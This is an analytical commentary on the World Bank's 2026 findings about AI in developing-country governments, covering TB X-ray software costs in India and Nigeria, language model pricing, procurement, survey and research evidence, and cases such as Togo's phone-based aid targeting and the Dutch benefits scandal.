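*Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening* (Raval, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compared software with radiologists at public health facilities in India. The World Bank presents its results alongside those of *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* (Garg, John and colleagues, 2025), which studied screening camps for nomadic communities in northeastern Nigeria. Both studies tested qXR, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai.

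| | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to the software | A radiologist reads the X-ray | Staff ask about symptoms and take no X-ray |
| X-ray machine included in the cost | No | Yes, $75,000 |
| What the study priced | One reading | One confirmed case of tuberculosis |
| Cost with the software | 30 rupees ($0.36) | $773 |
| Cost with the alternative | 100 rupees ($1.21) | $636 |

The Indian clinics were already taking X-rays, so the only question was who should read them. The Nigerian camps first had to buy a portable X-ray machine, which cost eight times as much as the $9,000 software license. The two results are therefore compatible, since software can read X-rays cheaply even where X-rays are an expensive way to look for tuberculosis.

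### How firm the Indian saving is

The Indian result depends heavily on how fast radiologists work and how many patients come. Raval and colleagues assumed that a radiologist spends five minutes on each X-ray. If each took one minute, a human reading would cost about 33 rupees, almost the same as qXR. The 100 rupees for a human reading includes about 13 for a data entry clerk, whom a clinic using qXR would presumably still need.

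The study priced a second program, Genki, at 22 rupees a reading. Genki has a fixed cost per center, and the six Chennai centers that used it screened 93,486 people in a year. At a center with 2,731 patients, the number in the radiologists' group, Genki would cost about 105 rupees a reading, slightly more than a radiologist. Such a license is therefore hardest to justify on cost alone at small rural clinics, where radiologists are scarcest.

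The World Bank also reports that qXR was more accurate than human readers. Raval and colleagues based this comparison on a combination of earlier studies, not on tests of the Indian patients. In those studies, qXR correctly cleared 68 percent of people without tuberculosis and human readers cleared 50 percent. But the human figure comes from a single study of 1,032 people. Among those same people, and at the same sensitivity, qXR cleared 49 percent and the human reader cleared 42 percent, a gap of 7 points instead of 18.

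One of the study's headline figures, a saving of 9,865 rupees per case interpreted with qXR, is unreliable, since a radiologist's reading costs only 100 rupees. The same method makes Genki more expensive than a radiologist, even though each Genki reading costs less. The model apparently compared total spending on groups of very different sizes. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, a review of experience in developing countries, nevertheless cites the figure, but as the saving per case detected.

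### What eight more cases were worth

In Nigeria, 5,297 people came to 66 camps in the second half of 2022. Staff asked everyone about symptoms and took an X-ray, which allowed Garg and colleagues to work out what several screening rules would have found and cost:

| Who should get a laboratory test | Tests | Cases found | Total cost | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have coughed for two weeks or more | 394 | 34 | $40,740 | $1,198 |
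| People with any symptom | 906 | 77 | $48,939 | $636 |
| People with an AI score of at least 0.50 | 424 | 76 | $56,589 | $745 |
| People with an AI score of at least 0.30 | 738 | 81 | $61,424 | $758 |
| People with any symptom or a score of at least 0.30 | 1,021 | 85 | $65,704 | $773 |

The World Bank compares the last row with the second. Adding X-rays and software to questions about symptoms found eight more cases for $16,765, or $2,096 each. The Bank correctly concludes that this raised costs significantly, but it leaves out the researchers' conclusion that the combination is cost-effective. The researchers compared the combination with the first row, the traditional rule of testing people with a long cough, and it found 51 more cases for about $490 each.

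The World Bank's comparison is more useful for a program that wants to improve. A program that now tests only people with a long cough can start by also asking about fever, night sweats and weight loss, which finds 43 more cases at $191 each and needs no machine. It can then decide separately whether to pay $2,096 for each further case. That may well be worthwhile, because people without symptoms can spread the disease and questions about symptoms won't find them. The study doesn't put a value on finding a case, so it can't show whether the additional spending is justified.

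The table may also understate the cost of symptom screening. Staff got a sputum sample from only 29 percent of the people with symptoms, mostly because the others couldn't produce a good one. Nearly all of the people without a sample had clear X-rays, so few were likely to have tuberculosis. Testing them too would have added at least $26,000 and brought the cost of symptom screening to about $75,000. Testing only people with suspicious X-rays would then have been cheaper and found about as many cases. If new tests that use a swab instead of sputum make it possible to test everyone, software that rules people out could become much more valuable.

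How screening methods compare on cost also depends on the share of patients without symptoms, which was about 10 percent of cases in the camps but 36 percent in Nigeria's national survey. Garg and colleagues estimate that if the share were about 30 percent, X-ray screening alone would cost no more per case than asking about symptoms. At least one author works for the Stop TB Partnership, which supplies X-ray equipment and software to tuberculosis programs, but the study includes enough detail for others to redo the calculations.

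In other countries, too, whether AI is cost-effective depends on what it is compared with. According to Garg and colleagues, a study in three Brazilian prisons found that an early version of CAD4TB cost more and missed more cases than giving everyone a laboratory test. The trial in Blantyre did not find its X-ray screening cost-effective over eight weeks. The review *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* describes an analysis in the Philippines that put the cost of saving a year of healthy life at 43,376 pesos with AI and 47,667 with human readers. This 9 percent saving is smaller than the 70 percent in India, probably because the Philippine figure covers a whole screening program and reading the X-ray is a small part of it.

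### The price of language models

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In late 2022, a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT cost about $20 per million tokens. By late 2024, the price for that level of ability had fallen to about seven cents, according to Stanford University's AI Index. At those prices, the cost of a 4,000-token consultation would have fallen from eight cents to less than a thirtieth of a cent.

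Few buyers save that much, because they switch to better models as new ones come out. Penda still paid four cents per patient in 2025, partly because it used a much stronger model and ran it several times during each visit. The same conversation can also cost more in Hindi or Tamil than in English, because it takes more tokens.

The World Bank warns that assistants based on language models are "particularly expensive to run at scale". The expense depends on how the supplier charges. At Penda's cost of four cents a visit, ten million visits a year would cost $400,000, which many health ministries could afford. If a supplier charged $10 a month per user, licenses for 50,000 health workers would cost $6 million a year, whether or not they used the tool.

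The Bank also says that AI companies are selling below cost to gain market share, so it is unclear how long fees will keep falling. It cites two papers from 2024, which can't show how prices compare with costs in 2026. The risk is still worth planning for, because if the price of Penda's model rose tenfold, to 40 cents per patient, the clinics' savings of about 15 cents on antibiotics would no longer cover it.

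Open models offer some protection, since a buyer can move the same model to a cheaper host or run it on its own computers, but only if the rest of the system doesn't depend on one company's products. Suppliers also sometimes withdraw old models, and a careful clinic then has to pay to test the replacement, even if it costs the same to use.

### Buying without getting stuck

In Chapter 8, the World Bank describes how a ministry can become dependent on a supplier before signing a contract. A company offers a cheap or free pilot, or a donor pays for one. Staff then enter records, correct mistakes and adjust the settings, which makes the tool more useful and harder to replace. By the time the ministry invites bids, it has in practice already chosen a supplier. The Bank therefore wants governments to apply their purchasing rules to pilots too. At a minimum, a ministry could ask for the full-scale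 price in writing before a pilot begins.

The Bank says governments should own the logs, corrections and settings that build up as people use the tool, and suppliers should hand them over in a format that other software can read. It also says contracts should limit price increases, avoid exclusivity and allow the government to invite new bids. For high-stakes tasks, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits, it advises that the agency be able to replace the supplier or the model without rebuilding everything around it.

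These are good terms, but a small country may not be able to get them. A supplier can refuse or charge extra, and the right to take the data elsewhere is of little use if nobody in the ministry knows how to move it. The Bank therefore recommends a small permanent team with its own budget and authority over suppliers. It also repeats an unmeasured rule of thumb from experienced practitioners that governments could get 85 percent of what they need for 10 percent of the usual cost if they started small and kept improving. The Bank has better evidence that large projects are risky. In research on information technology projects in general, about one in six cost around three times as much as planned.

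The supplier's pricing method also determines who loses money if few patients come. qXR cost the Indian clinics 25 rupees per scan, so a quiet clinic paid little. Genki cost about 283,000 rupees a year per center for unlimited scans. At these prices, Genki becomes cheaper above roughly 11,000 scans a year. Bashir, Kik and colleagues (2022) modeled a national program in Pakistan in *Economic analysis of different throughput scenarios and implementation strategies* and, according to Garg and colleagues, also found unlimited use cheaper than paying per image. At very busy sites, screening with CAD4TB can cost as little as 25 cents, according to *Can we optimise the TB response amid funding constraints*, which adds that many programs underuse X-rays. A program unsure how many scans it will do could pay per scan for the first year and then switch.

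Governments can also tie payment to results. In Rwanda, a public agency can describe a problem instead of a product, and companies compete in stages to solve it. Buyers can promise to purchase any tool that meets set requirements, which gives companies a reason to build one.

The difficulty is choosing which result to pay for. A supplier that is paid for each tuberculosis case found would want a low threshold for testing, because the clinic pays for the additional laboratory tests. In the Nigerian camps, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 found five more cases but required 314 more tests. A fairer contract would pay for confirmed cases and deduct the cost of tests on healthy people.

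The World Bank suggests that several countries could buy AI together, as many do with vaccines through the alliance Gavi. Tuberculosis programs can already do something similar through the Stop TB Partnership's Global Drug Facility, which publishes a catalog with prices for portable X-ray machines, AI software and laboratory tests. A health ministry can at least use the catalog to check whether a supplier's quote is reasonable, and to see that an X-ray machine will cost far more than the AI.

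## What purchase records, surveys and research reviews show

Nayyar's team searched millions of public contracts to find out which AI tools governments have bought. The World Bank also surveyed governments about their use of AI and drew on a new review of health research. Governments have mostly bought predictive software for their own administration, while many officials use chatbots on their own initiative. There is very little research on whether AI helps frontline health workers in poor places; the review found 17 studies that measured the effects.

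### What governments buy

Nayyar's team collected 6,127,564 contracts from the European Union's tender database, the World Bank and the Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes the publication of government contracts. The team then used language models to pick out the contracts for AI and sort them. The notes in Chapter 5 identify the model as GPT-5, but *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek and Gemini as the models that picked out the AI contracts. The two accounts may describe different steps.

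The models flagged 17,865 contracts as AI-related, about three in every thousand. Because AI contracts are so rare, even a small error rate would matter. If the models had wrongly flagged just one in every thousand ordinary contracts, about 6,100 of the 17,865 would have nothing to do with AI. Neither Chapter 5 nor the public description of the data gives an error rate, and Nayyar and colleagues don't guarantee that a rerun would sort the contracts exactly the same way.

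The World Bank reports that 88.7 percent of the AI systems served internal functions of government. Some 78.5 percent used predictive models or optimization, which searches for the best way to allocate something, and only 7.6 percent used generative AI. The notes to two charts in Chapter 5 make it possible to break down the first figure by income:

| Country group | Back-end contracts | Front-end contracts | Back-end share |
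|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 338 | 36 | 90.4% |
| Lower-middle-income | 1,302 | 149 | 89.7% |
| Upper-middle-income | 1,190 | 146 | 89.1% |
| High-income | 11,156 | 1,443 | 88.5% |
| All | 13,986 | 1,774 | 88.7% |

High-income countries signed 80 percent of these contracts, so the overall figure mostly reflects their purchases. But the back-end share is almost the same in every income group, which makes it more believable for poor countries. The table leaves out about 2,100 of the AI contracts, perhaps because the models couldn't classify them. Even if all of them were for the front end, the back-end share would be 78 percent.

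The more detailed figures for the poorest countries are uncertain. They are based on 36 front-end contracts from 15 countries, so a single contract changes any percentage by almost three points. Some of the contracts come from World Bank records, so the figures may also partly reflect what the Bank chose to finance.

The purchase records contain little information about AI in clinics, schools and courts. For the front end, low- and lower-middle-income countries mainly bought early warning systems and AI for farming, transport and biometric identification, such as face recognition. For the back end, they mainly bought decision support, satellite image analysis and early warning systems. None of the main categories is specific to medicine, teaching or justice. Decision support might include software that reads X-rays, as well as software that picks tax returns to audit.

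The World Bank sees the back end as the better fit for AI and notes that early adopters have concentrated on it. Contracts are good evidence of where adopters have concentrated but weak evidence that AI fits better there, because a purchase shows only that somebody expected a tool to work. Even a contract for software like the Dutch welfare fraud system would count in favor of the back end. Counting contracts also gives a chatbot for ten million citizens the same weight as a program for one office.

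Some uses of AI never produce a government contract. For example, an official can open a free chatbot, a donor can pay for a pilot, or a network of schools can try out its own tool, as happened with Rori. The Bank acknowledges that contracts may not capture every use in government. The missing uses are probably concentrated at the front end, where the tools are often free or come from charities.

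### What governments report

A survey can find AI tools that were never bought and so don't appear in purchase records. The World Bank contacted authorities in 129 economies for its AI and Data for Better Governance Survey. It sent a core module to the ministry or agency in charge of digital government. The survey also had two modules for each of six areas (health, education, tax, public finance, the civil service and procurement), but none for courts.

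Sixty economies completed at least one module, and 57 completed the core one. These included 12 low-income and 12 lower-middle-income economies. The World Bank's article on the results, *How are governments using AI?*, reports that most of the responding governments use AI in some form. Even if all 60 did, they would make up less than half of the governments the Bank asked. A ministry with no AI and nobody in charge of it has little reason to fill in a long questionnaire, so the survey probably overstates how common AI is.

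The respondents described some inventive projects. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, an AI system helps mark state examinations. Burkina Faso has an assistant that helps citizens navigate the country's laws, and Uganda built one that answers civil servants' questions about personnel matters. These examples support the World Bank's point that poorer governments can innovate too. But the descriptions come from the governments themselves and give no results, so some of the systems could make many mistakes.

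In the survey, the main obstacles to using AI in services for the public were a lack of skills among citizens and frontline staff, poor connectivity, and weak support for local languages. Poorer countries were especially likely to report a lack of skills. More than 75 percent of the low- and lower-middle-income economies called language an important barrier, or at least 19 of the 24 if all of them answered.

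Most respondents were officials in digital agencies, who may know less about a nurse's skills than the nurse's supervisor does. The seven obstacles in the World Bank's chart also don't include cost or a lack of evidence that the tools work, though both could be good reasons not to buy. One of the seven is that people prefer in-person services or don't trust digital ones. But the Bank cites other survey research from 2024 in which people in developing countries were more willing than those in richer ones to use public services that involve AI.

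For work inside the administration, data is the more common problem. According to the World Bank, governments at every income level list data quality and availability among their main barriers to using AI. That answer can cover very different problems, such as two good databases that can't exchange records or a ministry's files being kept on paper.

Digital records aren't enough either. Suppose a court wants software to predict which disputes will settle. If its clerks have marked every finished case "closed", whether the parties settled, gave up or went to trial, those records can't be used to train the software. Somebody would have to go through the files and record how each case ended. The Bank calls such preparation important and often underrated. Much of an agency's knowledge may also exist only in old manuals or in the memories of its staff.

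Of the twelve governments in low-income countries that responded, 58 percent (presumably seven) also complained that they had no AI policies. One different answer would have changed that figure by about eight points.

### Electricity and internet in rural schools

According to 2024 figures, 32 percent of schools in rural Sub-Saharan Africa lack regular power and 68 percent lack consistent internet. These figures measure the connectivity problem directly rather than relying on officials' answers, and they suggest which tools could work where.

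If every school with consistent internet also has regular power, the schools fall into three groups:

| Rural schools | Share | What could run there |
|---|---|---|
| Regular power and consistent internet | 32% | Tutors that depend on a model in the cloud |
| Regular power only | 36% | Tools that run offline on a phone or laptop |
| Neither | 32% | Little, without solar panels or charging elsewhere |

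Offline tools could therefore reach more than twice as many of these schools as tools that need the internet. This is one of the best arguments for small AI, though it applies only to models that run on a device, not to services like Rori, which need a connection. A teacher's own phone may pick up a mobile signal where the school has no connection, though the teacher would then pay for the data.

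The table's figures are also upper limits on the share of schools that could use AI, because a school with electricity may own no devices or have nobody who can repair them. The figures count schools rather than pupils, so the share of children who could be reached may be higher or lower.

### Officials who use AI on their own

Generative AI accounts for much of government employees' AI use, though the contracts suggest it is a small part of what governments buy. In the survey, 44 percent of governments' internal AI use was by individuals for occasional tasks, such as summarizing a document or looking something up. The World Bank reports that about a third of governments in upper-middle- and high-income economies described their internal use this way. If both figures count governments, the share in poorer countries must be close to 60 percent.

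Other surveys also found that people in public services have taken up AI quickly. The World Bank cites evidence that two in five teachers and school leaders worldwide already use it. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) describes a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa. More than 70 percent used AI, but only 18 percent thought their governments used it effectively. Google sponsored the survey, and none of the ten countries is low-income.

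Occasional use can be legitimate, but the World Bank warns about "shadow AI", which employees use without their organization's approval. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026), an article for the information company Thomson Reuters, reports that 27 percent of government professionals use unapproved tools. The true figure may be higher, because people don't always admit to breaking rules. But Thomson Reuters sells AI products to governments, so it benefits if agencies worry about unapproved tools.

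A court clerk who pastes a custody file into a free chatbot, for example, gives a family's private details to a company that has no contract with the court. If the chatbot's summary leaves out an allegation of violence, the judge may never learn that a chatbot wrote the summary. The court also can't correct a pattern of such errors, because it keeps no record of them. A ban would probably just make people hide their chatbot use. An approved tool, with a short list of things never to type into it, might work better.

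Informal use also makes it harder to find out whether official tools work. Imagine a trial of an assistant that cuts errors in case files by 10 percentage points. If 40 percent of the staff in the comparison group get the same benefit from a free chatbot, the difference between the groups shrinks:

10 − 0.4 × 10 = 6 points

Six points is the right figure for a ministry deciding whether to pay for the assistant, because its staff will otherwise keep using free chatbots. But it understates how much AI reduces errors, so researchers should ask people in the comparison group which AI tools they already use.

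### From 280,000 papers to 17

For health care, a review of the research puts a number on how little governments have to go on. Anja Sautmann, who also worked on the study of health workers in Kano, wrote it with Jonas Weinert. *Artificial Intelligence Interventions to Support Frontline Healthcare Workers in Low-Resource Settings* (2026) is on the World Bank's list of background papers for its report. In March 2026, Sautmann and Weinert screened more than 280,000 papers from scientific databases with help from GPT-5. They found 9,762 about AI-based health interventions and then narrowed these down:

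| Filter | Studies left | Share of the 9,762 |
|---|---|---|
| Supports frontline staff at the point of contact | About 2,150 | 22% |
| Tested with the intended staff and real patients' data | Fewer than 390 | Under 4% |
| Took place in a low-resource setting | 57 | 0.6% |
| Measured a causal effect on health, quality or efficiency | 17 | 0.2% |

The first filter keeps tools for triage, prevention, screening and primary care. It excludes tools for other kinds of care, such as software that helps a surgeon plan an operation. This removes most of the papers, regardless of the quality of their research.

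The second filter removes more than four-fifths of what remains. Many developers test a model on written practice cases or stored data without having a health worker use it. This matters because, in the trials in Kenya and Nigeria, models that do well on exams helped health workers much less in clinics.

To pass the third filter, a study had to take place in a developing country or in a poor setting in a rich one, so some of the 57 studies may come from places such as underfunded clinics in the United States. The filter is still useful because a tool that works in a well-equipped hospital may fail where the power cuts out.

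The last filter keeps only causal studies, which measure what the tool changed. They need a credible comparison, such as similar clinics without the tool. The outcome could be patients' health, the amount or quality of care, or its cost. A study that reported only the software's accuracy, or whether nurses liked it, would not pass.

The title of the World Bank's chart of these results is misleading. It gives 0.2 percent as the share of articles on AI in health care that measure its impact, but that figure counts only those that also pass the other three filters. The Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, for example, measured impact on a very large scale but took place in a rich country's health service. More than 0.2 percent of the 9,762 papers must therefore measure impact, though the review's figures don't show how many do.

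The number of studies is more informative than the percentage. If researchers published another 10,000 papers on tools for surgeons, the percentage would halve, but a health minister in Malawi would know as much as before. The 17 studies are spread across triage, prevention, screening and primary care, which leaves perhaps a handful for each. Seventeen could be enough if they all tested one tool for one purpose. The World Bank doesn't report in Chapter 5 how many of the 17 found a benefit.

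The evidence is growing, though. A search of research published between 2009 and September 2021 found only ten evaluations of AI in real use in health care in developing countries. The later count of 57 used different rules, but the increase is probably too large for that alone to explain.

Much of the recent research covers older technology. In *AI for Health*, the research organization Rethink Priorities found limited data on outcomes for the most advanced tools and better evidence for more established methods. It also found that programs often combine AI with new equipment or training, and that studies rarely separate the effect of the AI. The Blantyre tuberculosis trial also did not isolate the AI's effect.

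The review covers tools that support health workers, so it is a poor guide to chatbots that patients use alone. It does not cover schools or courts.

### Whether so little evidence supports urgent adoption

Gill still wants governments to move fast. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the World Bank's press release for the report, he warns that "they must hurry" because AI is spreading faster than electricity and the internet did and depends more on context. The speed is a reason to prepare soon, but the dependence on context seems more like a reason for care, because a tool that works differently from place to place needs testing in each one.

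Other arguments for haste are stronger. People with undiagnosed tuberculosis may die while researchers plan a trial, and a better model may be available by the time the results come out. Where there is no doctor, even a mediocre tool could be an improvement.

People usually can't opt out of a system their government has adopted. If a welfare algorithm rejects a family, they have nowhere else to apply, while a patient who distrusts a private clinic's software may be able to use another clinic. Governments also find it hard to abandon a program once staff and suppliers depend on it.

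How these considerations balance depends on how likely the tool is to work. Suppose a ministry has 1,000 clinics and is considering a tool that costs $1,000 per clinic a year. If it works, the benefits are worth $3,000 per clinic a year; if not, they are worth nothing. The ministry could adopt the tool everywhere for five years. Or it could spend an extra $200,000 on a one-year test in 100 clinics and extend the tool to all of them only if the test succeeds. If the test always gives the right answer, the expected benefits minus costs are:

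| Chance that the tool works | Adopt everywhere now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 90% | $8.5 million | $7.2 million |

Testing triples the value of the doubtful tool, because if it fails the test, the ministry never pays for it in the other 900 clinics. With the promising tool, the delay loses more value than the test saves. The two plans break even when the tool has about a 70 percent chance of working. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. It is reasonable to hurry with a tool that has already done well in similar places, and much less so with one that has only passed an exam. A tool that could do serious harm would need a higher chance of working to justify skipping the test, since failure would then do more damage than wasting the price of the software.

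A ministry can often run a trial without delaying the rollout. Few governments could equip 1,000 clinics in one year, so most clinics will have to wait anyway. If the ministry draws lots to decide which clinics go first, those still waiting can serve as the comparison group.

### How to evaluate a tool

The World Bank accepts that the evidence is thin. It recommends that governments pilot AI tools, evaluate them and keep monitoring them, which would also add to the evidence for everyone else. It gives guidance on this in Chapter 8 and Spotlight 6. The Bank wants governments to assess a tool before and after they adopt it, checking how well the model performs, how the tool changes what people do, whether it improves the outcomes that matter, and whether it has unintended effects.

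In practice, a ministry could work through these checks in order of cost:

1. Run the model on a few hundred local cases with known answers, before anyone relies on it.
2. Give the tool to staff at a few sites and watch what they do with it.
3. Introduce it at more sites in random order, and compare outcomes with those at sites still waiting.
4. After adoption, check a fresh sample of cases at regular intervals.

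A tool that fails an early check never reaches the expensive ones. The order also helps to show what went wrong, including problems that a more accurate model would not have solved. Google's eye software passed the first check in Thailand but had problems at the second because of poor lighting, and clinicians at Penda Health often ignored sound advice.

For the third check, the number of sites usually matters more than the number of people. Like pupils at one school, patients at one clinic tend to have similar results, so each additional patient there adds less information than a patient somewhere else. Statisticians divide the number of patients by

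1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinics. Suppose ρ is 0.02. With 40 clinics and 100 patients at each, 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,340 unrelated ones. With 80 clinics and 50 patients at each, the same total is worth about 2,020. A ministry that runs its pilot in two showcase clinics will learn very little, however many patients they treat.

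Monitoring matters more for AI than for most purchases because the product can change after the ministry has tested it. The World Bank notes that updates and new data can alter a system's behavior without any change of policy. The cheapest safeguard is to rerun the cases from the first check whenever the supplier changes the model. Those cases need to stay secret from the supplier, because a developer who had them could train the model to pass.

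This is a lot to ask, and most rich countries don't do it. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, found that only 10 of 36 members report measuring the impact of AI in government. According to its *Adopting and governing AI in government*, 14 require a risk assessment before deployment and 11 conduct audits afterwards. A developing country that followed the World Bank's advice would be ahead of most OECD members.

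The first two checks depend heavily on local patients, languages and equipment, but neighboring countries with similar clinics could run a single large trial together for the third and split the cost.

Even a well-designed pilot is of little use if nobody acts on the result. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* approves of starting small but finds that most government AI is still in exploratory or pilot phases, with limited documentation. A ministry can make it more likely that a pilot leads to a decision by writing down, before it starts, which results would lead it to expand the tool and which would lead it to stop. If the ministry waits until the end, a disappointing result will be easier to explain away, because the supplier will want a sale and the staff may have grown fond of the tool.

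## Whether AI has led to better governance

AI has helped some governments collect taxes, distribute medicines and send emergency aid, but there is little evidence that it has reduced corruption or made officials more accountable. The most serious failure covered in the World Bank's report is the benefits scandal that led the Dutch cabinet to resign.

### What "better governance" could mean

The phrase "better governance outcomes" comes from the press, including the opening of RTHK's *World Bank warns developing countries to embrace AI* (2026). The World Bank claims less on its web page for the report, where the gains it calls "already visible" are quicker medical screening, more accurate weather forecasts for farmers and better lessons.

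A minister who read the news stories could expect at least four kinds of improvement:

- Faster service, so that people spend less time on taxes, permits and claims.
- Better allocation, so that aid, medicines and inspections go where they are most needed.
- Less corruption, because officials steal less or get caught more often.
- Decisions that people can understand and contest.

AI can increase a state's capacity, helping it act faster and allocate resources better, without strengthening the limits on its power, such as the right to contest a decision. A government that uses AI to identify every protester in a crowd within minutes is efficient, but few of its citizens would call that better governance.

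The World Bank's main examples cover most of these meanings, with very different results:

| Country and use | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, tax assistant | Faster service | Taxpayers saved nearly 12,000 hours in 2024 |
| Sierra Leone, medicine supply | Better allocation | Access to essential medicines rose by 19 percent |
| Togo, emergency aid | Better allocation | Phone records missed fewer poor people than maps would have |
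| Bangladesh, cash transfers | Better allocation | Phone records found fewer poor households than a survey |
| Brazil, municipal audits | Less corruption | Researchers made predictions, but no agency had used them for enforcement |
| Ukraine, public purchases | Less corruption | A nonprofit reviewed thousands of suspicious tenders |
| Netherlands, benefit fraud | Fewer false claims | The tax administration wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people |

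None of these systems was meant mainly to help people understand or contest a decision about themselves. Kenya's mediation software comes closest, since court staff find its assignments more transparent, but its main purpose is to settle more cases.

The 12,000 hours saved in Singapore equal about a year's work for six people, so the gains in speed are real but smaller than they can sound. The result from Sierra Leone is more important for poor countries, because their health services have too few medicines to divide among many clinics, and sending medicines to the right places costs much less than buying more.

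### Finding poor people through their phones

Many governments have no complete list of who is poor. Making one means visiting every household, which is slow and expensive. Phone records offer a shortcut:

1. Researchers survey a sample of households to find out how much each one consumes.
2. They match the survey answers to the households' phone records.
3. They train a model to predict consumption from patterns of phone use.
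4. They apply the model to everyone with a phone, and the program pays those with the lowest predictions.

Togo used this approach during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it needed to pay people quickly and without face-to-face contact. Its Novissi program combined phone records with satellite images, scored every mobile subscriber in the country and sent the aid as mobile money.

The World Bank writes that the phone method cut exclusion errors, meaning poor people the program missed, by 421 percent compared with choosing recipients by area. Errors can't fall by more than 100 percent. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) give the figure as 4 to 21 percent in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*, so a dash is apparently missing. If choosing by area would have missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would have missed between 40 and 48. They also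 estimate that the phone method would have missed 9 to 35 percent more people than methods based on a full register of households, which Togo didn't have.

Bangladesh allowed a direct comparison with a household survey. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, studied a cash program for the poorest 21 percent of about 106,000 households. They tested the phone method against a standard survey of what each household owns. If their accuracy figures hold for all the households, the results look like this:

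| How the program chooses | Share of poor households found | Poor households reached, out of about 22,300 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 21% | 4,700 |
| Phone records | 32% | 7,100 |
| Survey of assets | 52% | 11,600 |

Phone use in Bangladesh didn't reveal much about poverty. The researchers could not link 6 percent of households to any phone records, but even if all of these households were poor, they would account for fewer than half of the poor households that the method missed.

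The phone method is cheaper, and Aiken and colleagues argue that a program could pay out the money it saves. How much it would need to save is easy to work out. With a total budget B and a survey that costs C, the survey gets more money to the poor if

0.52 × (B − C) > 0.32 × B

or C < 0.38 × B

This treats phone records as free. With a budget of $6.6 million, the survey would be the better choice if it cost less than about $24 for each of the 106,000 households. The phone method makes more sense when the payments are small, the population is very large, or people can't wait for a survey.

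The results from Togo and Bangladesh conflict less than they seem to. Phone records identified poor people better than a crude method but worse than a careful survey, and Togo had no time for a survey during the pandemic. The World Bank also reports mixed results from Afghanistan, and concludes that the method is not yet a solution for finding poor people.

Phone-based selection also has a fairness problem that accuracy figures don't capture. Only 45 percent of households in Bangladesh considered it fair. If an official tells a family that it was turned down because it owns a motorcycle, the family can reply that the motorcycle belongs to a cousin. Hardly anyone could challenge the phone model's decisions in this way, because it used more than 1,500 features of people's phone use.

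### Predicting corruption in Brazil

In Chapter 5 of the World Bank's report, Nayyar's team says that nobody has yet used AI predictions of corruption in Brazilian municipalities for enforcement. A reader of the overview would assume that auditors do use them, because the World Bank writes there that AI models predict which municipalities are at higher risk, "allowing federal oversight bodies to focus their audits".

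In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025) trained a model to predict from a municipality's budget whether auditors would find corruption there. In their simulations, audits guided by the model found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits.

The simulations leave out two advantages of random audits, though. A mayor can't avoid a random audit by moving money to less suspicious budget lines, and a minister can't use one to target political opponents. Random audits also produce the data the model needs. If auditors went only to places the model flagged, they would never learn about new kinds of corruption in places it rated low-risk.

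Keeping some random audits would cost little. Suppose that 30 of every 100 random audits find corruption, compared with 60 of every 100 guided ones. A program with 80 guided audits and 20 random ones would find

80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3 = 54 cases

instead of 60, and would still be able to check whether the model works.

### What followed from Ukraine's warnings

Ukraine has gone further than Brazil, though mostly through work outside government. The state publishes its purchases on an electronic system called ProZorro. Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption nonprofit, runs a project called DOZORRO that uses machine learning to flag irregular tenders. The project also passes complaints from citizens and civil society groups to regulators and the police.

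The World Bank says in Chapter 6 that the project has reviewed thousands of risky tenders since 2017 and helped save "billions of dollars in public funds". It does not give the method used to calculate the savings, the number of contracts canceled or the number of people prosecuted. The savings per tender would also have to be very large. For example, saving $2 billion on 5,000 tenders would mean saving an average of $400,000 on each. That is possible for roads or power stations, but it would need evidence.

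Even if the total is right, AI deserves only part of the credit. Ukraine had to publish its contracts before machine learning could flag anything, and people still had to review the flags and file complaints. A flag may also be a false alarm, since a tender can attract a single bidder because only one company makes the product. The project's effect would be much clearer if it published whether a reviewer confirmed each flagged problem, whether an agency replied, and whether the contract changed.

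How the authorities respond to AI's predictions matters at least as much as the software. According to the World Bank, AI has had limited impact where enforcement is weak, even when its predictions were very accurate. The Bank cites illegal logging in the Amazon and fictitious companies set up to evade tax as examples.

The French tax administration had better results with a project that looks for undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs. The project initially recovered about €10 million. After the administration extended it nationwide and to other kinds of construction, it brought in €40 million in extra local taxes within two years, more than it had cost. Anyone can check a photograph for a pool, the owner clearly owes tax on it, and the agency that finds it can send the bill. A rigged tender is much harder to prove, and the investigators may report to the people who rigged it.

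### The Dutch benefits scandal

The Netherlands had the enforcement that Ukraine and Brazil often lack, which made its mistakes worse. The Dutch tax administration used an automated system to help decide which families to investigate for childcare benefit fraud. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the system treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk.

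The software selected families for investigation, but officials and the law caused most of the harm. As the authorities then applied the rules, a small paperwork error could force a family to repay a whole year of benefits. Many families couldn't find out what they had supposedly done wrong. A parliamentary inquiry later criticized the system's bias and lack of transparency.

A more accurate model would have led to fewer investigations of innocent families, but the rules would still have ruined parents who had forgotten a signature. The scandal is therefore a warning about harsh rules as well as AI. A government that automates a harsh rule will apply it faster and to more people.

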